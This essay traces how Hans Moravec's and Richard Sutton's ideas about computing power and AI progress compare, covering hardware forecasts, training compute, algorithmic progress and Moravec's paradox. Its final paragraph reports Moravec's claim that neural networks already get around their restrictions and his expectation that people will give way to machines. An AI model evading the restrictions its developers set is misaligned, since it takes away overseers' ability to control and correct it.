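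Elsewhere Sutton has been more definite. His slides give human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving. He made a calculation like Moravec's in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview with him and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab. The two hope to run a learning system with a trillion adjustable numbers on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton estimated that ten years of the usual trend would bring a hundredfold improvement, so the goal is plausible if 2,000 watts would be enough today.

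Moravec and Sutton disagree less about animals than it seems. Moravec uses animals as evidence that intelligence is possible and to estimate how much computing it takes. Sutton warns against a different use of that evidence, which is building in "how we think we think". He told Sequoia Capital that animals are a source of inspiration but not a constraint, and he admires squirrels for getting into bird feeders whatever people put in the way, much as Moravec admired the octopus that opened a fishbowl. Sutton wants to draw on animals' ability to learn, rather than anything in particular that they know.

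### A vision program on a faster computer

The hand-written program that steered Moravec's cart needed several minutes for each image. If it took five minutes, a computer a million times as fast would finish in 0.3 milliseconds. Moravec would reasonably expect a large gain, because the cart could move without stopping to compute and he could test a change to the program on a thousand images in under a second. But the program would interpret each image no better than before until somebody rewrote it to use the extra power. Sutton would expect it to perform worse than a system that used the same power to learn from examples.

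Moravec's and Sutton's predictions can both be right, because Moravec compares a program with itself on a slower machine, while Sutton compares it with a rival program on the same machine. But they disagree about how to use the extra computing power. Moravec would use it to run and compare more hand-written programs, and Sutton would use it for learning.

The history of computer vision supports Sutton's view. His slides attribute the advances since 2012 to large data sets, many parameters and long training. But a faster computer would not have been enough in 1976, because nobody had a large collection of labelled digital images to learn from. Synced reports that Sutton acknowledged in 2016 that the need for people to supply training data limits this kind of learning. Built-in knowledge can also remain useful when computers are fast. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that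 some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the known symmetries. If computers had been a million times more powerful but examples were still scarce, Moravec's program might have kept its lead for years.

### Did Sutton get the idea from Moravec?

*The Bitter Lesson* has no references and does not mention Moravec. The best evidence of a link is a graph in Sutton's slides from about 2015, which illustrates the "computational megatrend" and is labelled "figure by Hans Moravec, 1998". The same slides contain an early version of the bitter lesson. Sutton lists chess, Go, language and vision as fields where researchers wrongly thought that human ideas or human-written rules were the key. He also contrasts "design", which follows our intuitions about intelligence, with "meta-design", which fixes only general principles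 and leaves the rest to computation and data.

So Sutton knew Moravec's later work on hardware and used it to support the first step of his own argument. This does not show that he had read the 1976 essay, or that he took the rest of the argument from Moravec. He told Sequoia Capital that "The Bitter Lesson" came out of his long experience, including the years when symbolic AI dominated the field. He could also have met Moravec's thesis without reading the 1976 essay, because it was well enough known to have a name. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Bart Selman called the success of deep learning evidence for the "hardware hypothesis", which he credited to Moravec.

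Sutton has also brought up "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find chess and mathematics easy but seeing and moving hard, in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025) and with Sequoia Capital. The two men have similar views of what will follow human-level AI. Moravec's title *Mind Children* presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. In his 2016 talk, Sutton called AI our successor and said that bad successors are the fault of their parents. In *The future of AI* (2026), he described AI as an inevitable next step in the development of the universe. He ends the slides that include Moravec's graph by urging people to share power with AIs. The resemblance is close, but it is weak evidence of influence because other people have held such views too.

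### Are language models an example of the lesson?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge collection of human writing to predict the next piece of text. Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger ones. Sutton told Patel that these models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of text and lose to systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens. They would then be another case in which human knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

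Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Learning by trial and error requires some attempts to succeed so that they can be rewarded. If an untrained system solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, and one that has absorbed textbooks solves it once in a hundred, only the second succeeds often enough to learn much. Patel pointed out that models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of known rules, but has to discover the consequences of acting in the physical world. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then scale up, but said that in practice they had always become locked into it.

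By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they were an amazing scientific breakthrough, but that the skilful use of language was only about a quarter of intelligence. He also rejected using synthetic (computer-generated) data to make up for the shortage of text, because any program that generates it is far simpler than the real world. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth using. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, he replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. That is a fair point about how much human work the method needs, but it does not show that the method fails.

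Javed conceded that he had no objection to any amount of initial training, so long as the system kept learning afterwards. But he thought that developers would have to train new models from scratch, with algorithms that also learn how to learn, because existing models would forget too much. In a lecture at MIT that May, Sutton said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach would eventually replace language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

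Sutton's best precedent is AlphaGo, which began by studying human games and later lost to AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without them. But a Go program can play itself as often as its computers allow, and every game has a clear result. A system that learns by dealing with people or machinery has to wait for them to respond. More computation may therefore help it less, and starting from human writing may help it more than starting from human games helped in Go.

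## How Moravec's claims stand against the evidence, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (numbers that training adjusts). The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took it as evidence for the old minority view that simple neural networks become more intelligent when trained with far more data and computation. Gwern had long thought this view resembled "numerology", because nobody had a general algorithm that would keep improving with more computing power alone. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, and Gwern wrote that "it's Hans Moravec's world". Gwern was most impressed by Moravec's 1998 forecast that affordable computers would pass from lizard to mouse level in the 2010s and reach human level in the 2020s.

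In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) traces what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything to Moravec's 1976 essay. He had spent months at Oxford designing vision networks with built-in assumptions about images, but in early 2021 a simpler system trained with far more computation beat them. He now evaluates AI systems and believes in the theory.

Albanie gives the 1976 essay a little too much credit. The sentence he relies on most, that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, comes from the 1998 paper. The 1976 essay contains almost nothing about learning, and the system that beat Albanie's networks used its extra computation to learn. He also writes that betting against Moravec has been a great way to miss the big trends, but anyone who bet that human-equivalent hardware would not be available for a million dollars in 1986 would have won.

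### The hardware forecast

In 1998 Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It has 21,760 small processors that run at up to 2.41 billion cycles a second, and each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle. Its peak speed is therefore

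21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Gwern's inflation adjustment puts $1,000 in 1998 at about $2,200 today, enough to buy the card but not the rest of the computer. This is very close for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

The units are different, though. Moravec counted instructions, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. The figure for the card covers only arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, with every processor always busy. But the processors work in groups that must carry out the same instruction at once, and they often wait for data. The card's memory can supply about 450 billion numbers a second, so a program has to use each number some 230 times to reach the peak speed, which many programs cannot do. On the other hand, Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second for very coarse 4-bit numbers,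 over thirty times the forecast.

The comparison is fairest for edge detection, the task Moravec started from, because edge detection repeats the same simple arithmetic at every point of an image, which is what graphics processors do best. The comparison is much less fair for a program that makes a long chain of different decisions.

Memory has fallen further behind. In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the brain's memory at about 100 trillion bytes, about 3,000 times the card's 32 billion.

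In 1988, Moravec forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by 2030. The forecast was too cautious, although Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls it "remarkably accurate". Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which cost $699, passed that speed in 2017.

### Training and running

Moravec's brain comparisons estimate running compute, the operations per second needed to use a finished system. They leave out training compute, the total number of operations spent on producing it. For a modern language model this total is enormous. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A machine that matched Moravec's figure for the brain would need

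10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds,

or about 32,000 years, to do that much work.

GPT-3 needed less, about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for training. Gwern gives the figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| | Operations | Time at 10¹⁴ per second |
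|---|---|---|
| A person's first 20 years, by Moravec's estimate of the brain | 6 × 10²² | 20 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100 years |
| Threshold in California's law | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years |

By this measure GPT-3 had five times as much computation as a person gets while growing up, and Grok 4 about 8,000 times as much. Yet GPT-3 clearly did not match a twenty-year-old. Perhaps people learn more from each operation or start with a great deal that evolution has already worked out, or perhaps 10¹⁴ is too low. Moravec's estimate cannot distinguish between these explanations, because he compared the brain with a finished program.

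Running a model takes much less computation than training it. GPT-3 does roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token (a word or part of a word), or 350 billion in all. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would allow nearly 300 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks. Memory is again the difficulty, because at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 350 billion bytes, eleven times what the graphics card holds. Moravec expected large computers to do the training and smaller ones to run the results, but he never worked out how large the training computers would have to be.

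Moravec also did not expect anyone to spend so much on computers for AI. Gwern notes that in 1998 Moravec thought supercomputers with enough power would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. He thought AI would have to wait until that much power became affordable. This expectation was wrong, though it was reasonable after thirty years in which AI programs ran at 1 MIPS.

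Gwern puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4's at about $500 million. By these rough estimates, spending rose about a hundredfold in five years, while training compute rose about 1,600-fold. The remaining factor of 16 came from cheaper and better-used hardware, and is not far from Moravec's usual tenfold improvement every five years. At a constant budget, that trend would have taken sixteen years to produce the 1,600-fold increase.

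In 2020 Gwern argued that conviction was scarcer than hardware, and thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. It did set one off. Neither Moravec nor Gwern could have predicted from computer prices when companies would start spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

### Does the brain's computing power give a date?

Suppose that Moravec was right about both the brain and the price of computers. It would still not follow that AI should reach human level when the two lines cross. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes this objection in an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the date depends on three things:

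- how much computing power is available at each time
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms at each time
- how much computing power they would need, given what they know

Yudkowsky compares Moravec's method, which predicts human-level AI from the brain's computing power, with a prediction based on electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use both energy and computation differently from brains.

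Yudkowsky was attacking a newer forecast, from a 2020 report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report combined several biological estimates, including the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she found a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner. His objection is that the date can't be predicted from hardware, not that AI must be further away than the hardware suggests.

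The comparison with electricity overlooks that extra computation often improves a program, while extra watts do not. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that more computation had let researchers run more experiments, tune the scoring rules of chess programs, train neural networks, and use algorithms that had previously been impractical. He wanted forecasts to include computing power, human labour and time, but to give computing power the most attention because it had grown by far the most.

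Knowledge and computing power can also partly replace each other. Astral Codex Ten points out that somebody with no idea how to build AI could in theory rerun evolution inside a computer and wait. Somebody who knows more needs less computation. The brain's computation was enough for the design evolution found, but human engineers might need much more or much less. An estimate of the brain's computation usefully narrows a very wide range of possibilities, but it doesn't justify predicting a particular year.

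Yudkowsky's critics also disputed what Moravec had predicted. In the imaginary conversation, Moravec projects "strong AI" around 2010. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, traced this date to the hardware forecasts in *Mind Children* for 2010 and 2030. He took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo first cited a reader who took the book to predict human-level machines by 2028, then looked through it and found that this forty-year forecast was about hardware. The closest he found to a date for AI itself was a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

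Gwern defended the 1998 version on the grounds that Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would be cheap, and that serious research could begin only once researchers had it. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have adjusted a wrong argument after ten more years passed. Gwern's reading fits the text better, but it makes the forecast harder to refute, because Moravec could still be right however long AI takes after the hardware becomes cheap.

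In the 1978 article, Moravec predicted smart machines by 2010, basing the date on the pace of animal evolution rather than the brain's computing power. That prediction failed. His looser prediction in *Mind Children* still has twelve years left.

### How much came from better methods

Moravec's stronger claim, that AI improves at the pace of its hardware, is difficult to test because researchers also grew more numerous and found better methods while computers got faster. As Shulman acknowledged, if computing power and labour had always grown together, nobody could tell from their history which had contributed more.

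One way to separate the contributions of hardware and software is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Christiano asked for such an experiment in chess, and a researcher, Hippke, carried it out. It compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program that still used hand-written scoring rules. The newer software would have let somebody win in 1995 with about 50 times less computation, while newer hardware would have let them use far more than 1,000 times as much. By that test, hardware had contributed more. But if the aim is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software becomes more important, because the old programs can hardly reach that level on any computer.

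Other tasks show this limit even more clearly. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computation would let Eliza-style chatbots, which turn the user's words around with a few fixed rules, compete with GPT-3. It would not, and faster computers would not have made most of the other programs of Moravec's time succeed either, which casts doubt on his 1976 claim that most problems already had brute force solutions.

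Mark Xu's explanation is that each algorithm makes good use of extra computation up to some level and then gains very little. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they raise that level, and they may be only slightly better than the old ones on small computers. This does not explain why performance should keep following the same smooth curve as one algorithm replaces another, a pattern Kosoy found suspicious.

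Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how much computation and better methods had each contributed to progress in language models. They collected more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula that predicted each model's score from its size, its training data and its date, which stood for improvements in method. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Even so, growth in computation accounted for more of the improvement than better methods did.

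The weakness of this approach is that it attributes to the date everything the formula fails to explain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models and retrained them, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Other improvements in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving the total below 100.

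Scale explained most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, using both transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older kind that reads text one step at a time. The transformers' advantage grew with model size. Suppose a new method halves the computation a small model needs, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. After a millionfold increase, it would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 2 × 2⁶ = 128. Including such effects, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers. Part of this figure depends on extrapolating to models larger than the ones they trained.

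This is good evidence for a modified version of Moravec's claim. Much of what looks like progress in ideas was useful only because researchers had the computing power to exploit it, and somebody who discovered the transformer on a KA-10 would have had little reason to be excited. But McCarthy's point also holds. Researchers would have gained much less by using the same computation on larger LSTMs, and the growth of hardware did not reveal what to replace them with.

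### Theorems before housework

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while no robot could match an ordinary person's dexterity. This is roughly the pattern Moravec's paradox describes.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined robots that were far better than people at reasoning but only their equals at seeing and moving, which fits the same order. But language models learned to write and do mathematics without passing through the stages he proposed in the 1990s, when he expected successive generations of robots to have the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before they reached human level. In questions for Moravec, Gwern describes language models as "physically incompetent" and asks whether their success refutes the idea that intelligence needs a body.

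Household robots have made some progress. Moravec said in April 2026 that his Roborock vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him. But cooking a meal or repairing a tap is much harder for a robot than cleaning a floor.

Moravec explains the order by arguing that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, so these take far more computation than they seem to. That may be part of the reason, but robots remain clumsy even though developers now have more computing power than he thought a whole human brain needed. A shortage of examples probably matters more. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning that a model can learn from, but they have recorded very little of what their hands feel and do when they fold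 a shirt.

### What Moravec thought in 2026

Moravec largely stopped giving interviews in the early 2000s, when he turned to his industrial robot company, Seegrid. The conversation Huxiu describes is probably the one behind *New York* magazine's article "Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?", because Gwern prepared questions that April for an interview expected to appear there.

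Moravec was 77 and retired, and spent much of his time on an iPad, talking to ChatGPT about nuclear energy and starship design. He thought AI was more or less on the track he had predicted and would not take much longer. When asked about his foresight, he said that sometimes one is just lucky. He also said his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote his books.

But Moravec was wrong about how the programs would work. Huxiu reports that he expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed and coded for particular abilities. He did not take neural networks seriously, though Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop their modern form, worked on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Gwern was therefore mistaken in 2020 to count Moravec among the "diehard connectionists", the few people who had believed in neural networks all along.

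Moravec dismissed neural networks because they copied a structure nobody understood. He compared them to a cargo cult, whose followers build a control tower and aeroplanes out of bamboo and expect them to work. As Huxiu remarks, other researchers had used much the same argument against him, since they thought more computing power could not produce intelligence unless people understood intelligence first. In 1998 Moravec described how programs on faster machines could set their own adjustable numbers better than people could, but he apparently did not expect the same process to produce the modules themselves.

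The mistake also affects what he thinks will happen to people. When he wrote about intelligent robots as humanity's children, he assumed their makers would decide every detail of what the robots wanted and write it into the code. Developers cannot do that with a network that learns from data. Moravec told the interviewer that neural networks already get around their restrictions, which suggests that such restrictions will not work very well. He has said that no species lasts forever, and he still expects people to give way to machines.
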